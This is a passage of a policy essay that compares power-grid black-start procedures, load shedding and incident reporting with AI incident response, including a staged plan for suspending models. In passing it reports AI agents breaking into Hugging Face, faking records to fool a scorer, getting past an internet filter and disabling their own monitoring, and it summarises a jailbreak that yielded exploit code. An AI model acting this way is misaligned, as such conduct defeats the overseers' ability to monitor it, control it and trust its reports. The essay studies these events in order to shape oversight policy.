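Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps and fans. Operators therefore select a few plants that can start without outside power, an ability called black start. They use these to start other plants, and reconnect customers in small blocks to keep the frequency steady. They join the restored areas once their frequencies match.

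### Which of these conditions AI meets

Load shedding works because everyone on the grid sees the same frequency. An AI provider instead sees error rates, complaints and misuse reports, which can conflict. For example, a new safety filter that blocks too much may increase complaints while reducing misuse.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) outlines a common scale for one kind of warning, reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic is drafting the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks the jailbreak works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The scale would help companies and governments compare reports, but the outline doesn't set a score at which a government should step in. The scale also wouldn't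 cover failures that involve no attack, such as a triage system that omits drugs.

Disconnecting customers nearly always relieves a shortage of power, although it can worsen high voltage, as in Spain. Withdrawing an AI model may do more harm than leaving it running. Suppose a triage model omits an important drug from 2% of notes, but rushed nurses working on paper omit one from 3%. Suspending the model would then raise the share of notes missing an important drug from 2% to 3%.

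Grid operators also know in advance who can order power cuts. Once power returns, the electrical failure is over, even though its victims may not recover. But suspending an AI agent does not retrieve patient records it has already sent elsewhere, and a developer cannot recall attack instructions that users have published or weights that a thief has copied.

An open-weight model has no central operator who can disconnect it. The developer can take down its download page, but every existing copy keeps working. A regulator would have to find the organisations running those copies and persuade or order each one to stop.

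### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it.

Both came out on 9 June. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

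The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and left its other models running. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status page, shows a notice at 8:50 p.m., though access may have ended earlier.

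The department issued the order in an "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Miami Herald reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order: a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the department require licences for specific exports.

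Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both grounds uncertain. The regulation concerns military-intelligence uses linked to certain countries, yet the order covered every foreign national. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it, because users receive answers and never see the weights or source code. The department could argue that a rival with enough answers can use them to train a copy, but its earlier guidance says potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

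The danger was also disputed. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, whose Chinese developer publishes its models' weights. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. The government's case is harder to assess because the decision rested on its own evaluation of the risks, according to the official in charge of export controls, whom S&P Global quotes.

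The Next Web reports that many users went back to GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models. Switching was not always simple. *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night* (Kondratiuk, 2026) describes running a critical workflow on a backup model the next day. A reader's comment on the post mentions prompts that needed restructuring and mismatched tool-use formats. The reader was most worried by a step that did nothing and gave no error, which, unlike an ordinary outage, could easily go unnoticed.

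Customers of the German company Blockbrain lost nothing, according to Cash.Online's *Gründliche Prüfung statt Hype*. Blockbrain had not yet approved Fable 5 because it was still checking Anthropic's new rule of keeping customers' data for 30 days, and its platform offered more than 40 other models. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) predicted little immediate economic damage in Europe, since companies had had only days to become dependent on the model. A hospital that had used it for a year would have been much worse off.

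The suspension still alarmed some European researchers. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that some called for European models, while another argued that Europe should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency withdrawal.

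The settlement also set no procedure for the next emergency. Spencer Fane notes that Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on release standards. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, but set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Meanwhile, OpenAI was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners after a similar government request, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

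### When developers stopped their own work

Later that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training and testing. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. It then paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports this pause lasted two weeks and covered training to prepare the latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

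Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

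OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

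A developer can pause training on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a product, because a pause doesn't take a working service away from a hospital. But a pause helps only if the developer notices the problem, and in July OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI's condition for resuming in September was its own confidence, which outsiders can't measure.

### A staged procedure for AI

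An AI version of load shedding needs smaller steps that a provider can take before suspending a model. Suppose a provider's system writes triage notes for 50 hospitals and can reorder their queues. Its emergency plan might look like this:

| Stage | Trigger | Who decides | Users to protect first | Test for restoring service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit tools | One confirmed action outside the system's permissions | The provider's duty engineer, or a hospital for its own system | Hospitals that rely on the notes: keep those running and stop the queue changes | Engineers find the cause, and the system stays within its permissions in unannounced tests |
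| 2. Limit customers | Errors or misuse concentrated in one group of users | The provider's incident manager | Emergency departments: restrict unverified accounts first | The problem does not return as access rises to 5%, 25% and then 100% |
| 3. Revert to an earlier version | Drug omissions in 20 of 1,000 checked notes, when 10 is normal | The incident manager, or the regulator if the provider delays | Hospitals that have never tested the earlier version: move them to paper forms | The repaired version passes all the tests required for approval |
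| 4. Suspend | Serious harm continues, or no earlier version is safe | The provider's chief executive or a named official at the regulator | Emergency departments: warn them first and switch them to reserved capacity elsewhere | An outside tester confirms the repair, and a few hospitals try it before the rest |

Where to start depends on the failure. If the system omits drugs, the provider should go straight to stage 3, because removing the queue tool would not improve the notes. If an agent copies passwords, the duty engineer should cut off its tools at once, then suspend it if the earlier version might do the same. The switch has to be outside the agent's reach, because OpenAI's agents disabled some of their own monitoring in October.

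A shortage of computing capacity needs only stage 2, and the grid's method, load shedding, works almost unchanged. The number of waiting requests is a clear sign of the shortage, and turning some away relieves it if users' software does not keep resending them. Load shedding applies only partly to behavioural errors and misaligned conduct, because someone has to work out what is wrong and whether withdrawal would help.

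Under this plan, the Fable 5 case would probably have gone no further than the first two stages. Anthropic could have limited security-related requests to verified customers while CAISI examined Amazon's report. The repair that ended the suspension was about as narrow as this restriction.

The official who can order a suspension must be able to act before a hearing, but the provider should get a prompt review afterwards. Thomas would let only the government supervisor suspend a model after release, while the industry body handled lighter measures such as stricter monitoring. He would allow appeals to a federal court. He designed this process mainly for developers that break rules, so an emergency version would also have to cover a dangerous fault in a model whose developer had followed them.

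### Setting the triggers

Suppose each of the 50 hospitals checks 20 notes a day, making 1,000 in total, and the model normally omits a drug from 1% of notes. The number of omissions will vary from day to day by chance. The provider can calculate how often a trigger would go off for no reason, and how often it would catch a real doubling of the error rate:

| Daily omissions needed to trigger | False alarms a year | Chance of catching a doubled error rate on the first day |
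|---|---|---|
| 15 | About 30 | 90% |
| 20 | About 1 | 53% |

The higher trigger looks better for a full reversion, since it has a 78% chance of detecting the doubled rate within two days. The lower trigger could prompt an engineer to investigate without withdrawing anything.

If a trigger is too low, the provider will repeatedly withdraw service and find nothing wrong. Hospitals may then stop reporting omissions to avoid losing the system. If a trigger is too high, patients or outside organisations will report harm before the provider acts, or the provider will have to go straight to suspension.

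The Texas grid showed a similar weakness in 2021, when the frequency stayed dangerously low for minutes without setting off automatic load shedding. An AI provider needs one trigger for a sudden jump and another for a moderate problem that persists. For example, it might investigate after five consecutive days with at least 13 omissions each, even if no day reached the single-day trigger of 15.

### Restarting without the failed model

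An AI provider faces a version of the black-start problem if its engineers need the failed model to search logs or write repairs. The Hugging Face investigators were in a similar position when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Fable 5 order created a different difficulty by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models the company had to repair.

Each provider therefore needs written recovery instructions, ordinary software for searching logs, and staff who have practised working without the main model. A tested second model on separate systems could also help.

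NERC requires operators to test each black-start plant at least once every three years. AI recovery tools change faster and need testing more often, perhaps after every major update. Testing alone may not be enough, though. In a 2023 joint study, FERC, NERC and Texas RE found that most of the black-start plants in Texas had problems during the 2021 freeze, when the grid might have needed them.

Service should also return gradually. After a long winter power cut, heaters all switch on at once, so demand can be higher than before the failure. An AI service can face a similar surge from delayed requests. If the hospital's triage system is down for six hours and 20 patients arrive each hour, staff also have 120 paper notes to enter. Until they do, the restarted system may have no record of drugs that those patients received during the outage.

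The restored model may also behave differently. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that one group's debugging score for Fable 5 fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after the model's return. The group blamed the new filter for sending too many requests to the older Opus 4.8. Nobody had independently verified the scores, though a drop would be consistent with Anthropic's warning about the filter.

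Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* explains that agents on its platform that had moved to Opus 4.8 did not switch back until customers changed the setting. After a restart, a hospital should therefore check which model is answering, then rerun its triage tests before staff rely on the notes again.

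## Reporting failures and learning from them

After service returns, someone has to find out what went wrong and warn others who have the same weakness. Grid companies send a short compulsory report, usually within a day or so, and then study the cause for weeks or months. AI laws have begun to require such reports, but outsiders can study the cause only as far as the developer lets them.

### How the grid reports and studies failures

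Size usually determines whether a grid company has to report a failure. NERC's *Event Reporting*, a standard that FERC approved in 2018, covers events such as:

- losing 2,000 megawatts of generation within a minute, or 1,400 in Texas
- an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes, or 200 for smaller companies
- disconnecting at least 100 megawatts of demand in an emergency
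- 30 minutes in which a control centre cannot monitor or control the grid

The company has 24 hours to report after recognising the event, or until the end of the next business day if that is later. The U.S. Department of Energy's compulsory form, the *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, sets tighter deadlines for some events. A company has one hour to report an emergency disconnection of 100 megawatts, and six hours to report that more than 50,000 customers lost power for an hour or more. The final version is due within 72 hours.

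Companies must report these events even if nobody is harmed. If reserves replace a lost 2,000 megawatts before any customer notices, engineers can still learn from the near miss.

Some warning signs also fall below fixed reporting thresholds. The solar farms near Odessa lost about 1,100 megawatts in 2021, which was below the Texas threshold. NERC's separate, voluntary scheme for studying events covers smaller losses, including 500 megawatts from plants that use inverters. NERC (2024) counted about 11 such events between January 2020 and June 2023.

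NERC's *ERO Event Analysis Process* (2019) sorts events into five categories by their effect on the grid. WECC, NERC's regional body in the west, expects a draft summary from the company involved within 10 days. For the three most serious categories, the company also writes a full analysis of what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. The regional body can tell the company to preserve its data. Each event gets a code for its cause, so analysts can spot patterns across many companies. NERC then removes confidential details and publishes the lessons, and a pattern may lead to an alert or a change in the standards.

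Changing the standards is the slow part. In November 2020, after several widespread losses of solar power, NERC published a report with recommendations for the industry. NERC (2024) traces its plan to revise the reporting standard back to that report. NERC did not approve the revision until June 2026, more than five years after the report.

Investigators also need to put recordings from different places in chronological order. NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources* requires most recorders at these plants to keep time to within a thousandth of a second. Owners must keep recordings available for 20 days and hand them over within 15 days of a request.

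### The inquiry into the Iberian blackout

European law requires an expert panel to investigate a blackout as serious as the Iberian one. ENTSO-E set up the panel on 12 May 2025, two weeks after the collapse. Its 49 members came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and energy regulators. Engineers from the Spanish and Portuguese operators took part, but the two leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian operators that the blackout had not affected.

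The panel published a factual report on 3 October, about five months after the blackout, and discussed it with industry ten days later. The final report, with causes and recommendations, followed on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout. Publishing the facts first gave outsiders a chance to correct the sequence of events before the panel settled on an explanation. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports 22 recommendations, including mandatory voltage control in new power plants.

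The panel left questions of blame to national authorities, which should have made companies more willing to share data, but many still did not share it. Lusa's *Experts emphasise lack of data, no blame attributed in blackout report* (2025) says that the panel made about 150 formal requests for data and that some third parties refused consent. The panel could not reconstruct events accurately until August. ENTSO-E (2025) told the Spanish government that the panel's legal mandate covered data reported by the affected operators, so it had to write to Red Eléctrica to reach Spanish generators and local networks. Red Eléctrica's own decisions were part of what the panel was examining.

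Some data had never been recorded. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not determine why some generators disconnected before the blackout, because their owners had no usable fault recordings. Many clocks were also out of sync, so the panel could not always tell which event came first. It warned that its list of disconnections might be incomplete. Digital Substation adds that there were too few synchronised measurements to reconstruct the earlier oscillations fully.

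So even a well-staffed inquiry with a legal mandate left gaps. An AI regulator that copies the panel should also copy the newer rules on recordings and have the power to demand data directly from every company involved.

### What AI developers must report

The main AI reporting duties are in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

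| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving one of those models | First report in 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Same | Voluntary |
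| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Awaits the Act's high-risk rules, which do not apply yet |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
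| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The California deadlines come from the text the California Legislature passed. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that New York aligned some of its key definitions with California's but chose a much shorter deadline.

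Under the EU Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's definition is narrower. It covers four cases:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
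- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

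The first three apply only after people have suffered harm, or at least after enormous damage. A grid rule written this way would not cover the loss of a power station until somebody died. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so it would have to qualify as deception. Some agents wrote false records, but apparently to fool an automated scorer. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI and whether it made a catastrophe more likely. The EU code fits better because it mentions cyberattacks. But most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, and the Act mainly concerns models on the EU market.

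If the hospital's triage system left a blood thinner out of a note and the patient died, California's law would probably not require a report, since one death from a wrong note is neither a catastrophe nor an obvious loss of control. The EU's high-risk rules would cover the system because they explicitly list emergency triage, but someone would still have to suspect that the note contributed to the death before it was reported.

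For service outages, regulators could use the grid's approach almost unchanged and count the users affected and the hours the outage lasted. Behavioural errors need a reporting threshold based on how many wrong outputs reached people and how much harm each could do. For misaligned conduct, a regulator could require a report whenever an agent gets into a system it has no permission to use, even if it does no damage.

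A reporting deadline also has no effect until the developer notices the problem, and OpenAI noticed the July break-in later than Hugging Face did. Employees may notice a problem before managers admit it. CalMatters (2025) reports that SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical incidents.

Other developers will learn little from the reports themselves. The California Legislature exempted the reports from public records requests, and *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the state will publish only an annual summary without names. New York will do the same from 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Secrecy is sensible while a weakness remains unfixed, and many details of grid incidents are confidential too. But NERC also publishes lessons from individual events, whereas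 a hospital could not learn from a yearly total which check to add.

California's law also doesn't require a cause analysis. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a report has to cover basics such as the date and nature of the incident. The EU code does call for a root cause analysis, with a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, but the developer writes the analysis.

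Audits can find problems that the developer has missed or kept quiet about. Illinois has an AI audit law, and Brundage and colleagues recommend combining regular audits with extra reviews after serious incidents. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, made commitments in Paris on 9 November 2026. Libnanews (2026) reports that they promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, and that the meeting supported independent assessments and better incident reporting. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, so these promises are even looser than the White House accord, which has dates.

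### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. They examined the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning, far more than outsiders normally see. But the records of that reasoning belonged to OpenAI, and the investigators had no legal right to them comparable to the Iberian panel's mandate.

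The investigators also had much less time than the Iberian panel, which took five months just to establish the facts. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and the investigators published in August, so they had six weeks at most. Publishing quickly was valuable because other developers were running similar tests and could check their own systems. A factual report, followed by a longer inquiry, would have been better still.

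The volume of data was a bigger problem than missing data, and GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would take about 1,170 hours, which is more than half a year of work for one person but only three working days each for a panel of 49. Long files and the agents' reasoning would take much longer, but a larger team could at least have read enough to check whether the model's summaries were reliable.

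Even with this access, the investigators could not determine the agents' main motive or rule out hidden changes to the records. More staff might help determine the motive, but ruling out hidden changes requires records that agents cannot alter, which a developer has to set up before an incident.

Brundage and colleagues explain that developers usually grant outsiders access through private contracts, which let the developers influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They want auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training process and the company's decision records, and to interview staff. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality. They also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share, but the July inquiry shows that this approach is weak when a model is itself under investigation.

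An AI inquiry modelled on the Iberian blackout inquiry could include engineers from the affected developer, who know its systems, but have leaders from outside the company. Rival developers have the skills to lead it but might gain from a harsh verdict or from seeing trade secrets. METR, Redwood or a government testing centre would be a better choice, if the law gave them access to the records and enough staff.

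### Which findings outlast a model

The Iberian recommendations came out almost eleven months after the blackout, but most of the plants and lines they concern are still in service. At the recent pace, the leading AI model would change six or seven times in that period. An AI inquiry that took as long might explain a failure in a model that its developer had already retired.

Engineers can reconnect a faulty relay and test it again, but an AI error can be much harder to reproduce, even if the developer has kept the model. Suppose a particular patient record makes the triage system omit a drug in one of every 500 runs on average. An investigator who runs that record 500 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing the omission (0.998⁵⁰⁰), and it takes about 1,500 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. The investigator also needs the original instructions and settings, because the error might not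 occur under different ones.

A regulator could therefore adapt NERC's data-preservation orders. After a serious incident, the developer would keep the exact model, its instructions and settings, and the relevant logs until the inquiry ended. It would also need to keep ordinary logs for longer than the grid's 20 days. The routing fault that affected Claude in 2025 lasted 30 days, so under a 20-day limit, logs from the first ten days would have been deleted by the time engineers fixed the fault.

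Longer storage increases the privacy risk, because the logs may contain patients' records or private conversations. The hospital could keep the full triage notes and let a few investigators read them on site. The developer would keep only the model version, the time and a code that matches each request to the hospital's copy.

Some findings last much longer than the model they came from:

- Permissions: in July, a service for installing software gave agents a route to the internet. Any later agent could use the same route until OpenAI closed it.
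- Monitoring: OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the security tests. Replacing the model would have left the same blind spot.
- Release procedure: OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. The need to act on such doubts applies to every future release.

Findings about a model's error rate, or about the exact phrase that makes it fail, go out of date much faster. They are still useful as test cases, because a new model may share training data or methods with the old one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should include the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. An inquiry report could apply the same rule to its findings about one model version, while its recommendations on permissions and monitoring stay in place.

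Cause codes would also help here. If 40 incidents involved 12 models, but 25 of the incidents began with an agent that had more access than its task needed, a regulator could tighten the rules on access without knowing which model will come next.

### Harms that never become an event

All these reporting systems start only after an incident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence over society without any outage, attack or sudden takeover by AI. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. A government that relies on income tax has to keep workers reasonably healthy and willing to work. If AI does most of the work and a few companies pay most of the tax, the government has less reason to do so, even if everyone can still vote.

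Each step might look sensible to whoever takes it. A company that keeps people in jobs AI does more cheaply may lose customers to a competitor that uses AI instead. Losses in one area can make it harder to resist losses in another, for example if companies that profit from AI spend those profits lobbying against limits on its use.

There are good objections to this argument. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and have considerable political influence. Past automation removed most farm jobs in rich countries, and ordinary people gained political rights over much of the same period. AI that faithfully served its users could also help them notice a harmful law and organise against it.

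None of these objections is decisive. Today's workers protect pensions partly because they expect to retire, and former farm workers moved into jobs that still needed people. A personal AI adviser may help someone understand a bad law without giving them any more power to change it. The hardest problem for the thesis is that it gives no timetable, and almost any spread of AI can look like evidence for it. It is still speculative as a prediction about society as a whole.

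The claim that people lose skills in particular jobs is more modest and has some evidence behind it, such as the Polish colonoscopy study. In the hospital, nurses who have always used the triage system could gradually replace those who learned to write notes by hand. This change would not meet any threshold in the table of AI duties, and people might not notice it until an outage forced the hospital to use paper forms and few staff could use them well.

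Regular tests could show whether nurses are checking an AI's notes less carefully over time. Suppose nurses correct 5% of the notes in the first year and 1% in the fifth. Either the AI has improved or the nurses are checking less carefully. To find out, the hospital could put 100 known errors into copies of old notes each year and count how many the nurses catch. If they catch 80 in the first year and 50 in the fifth, their checking has clearly got worse. The hospital has to compare each result with the first year's, because a drop of seven or eight from one year to the next could easily be due to chance. Everyday checking may be even worse than the tests show, since nurses who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual.

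A national regulator could collect similar figures on influence, such as how often people who appeal an AI-assisted loan or benefits decision reach someone who can change it, and how often that person does. Existing periodic reporting duties don't cover this. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that large developers must send California quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from their own use of their models.

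A fall in unaided skill is not always a reason to use less AI, because patients may still be better off overall. The figures should have a minimum based on a real need. For example, if nurses could no longer handle 20 patients an hour on paper, even with the extra staff in the hospital's emergency plan, the regulator could require regular shifts without the triage system until they could.
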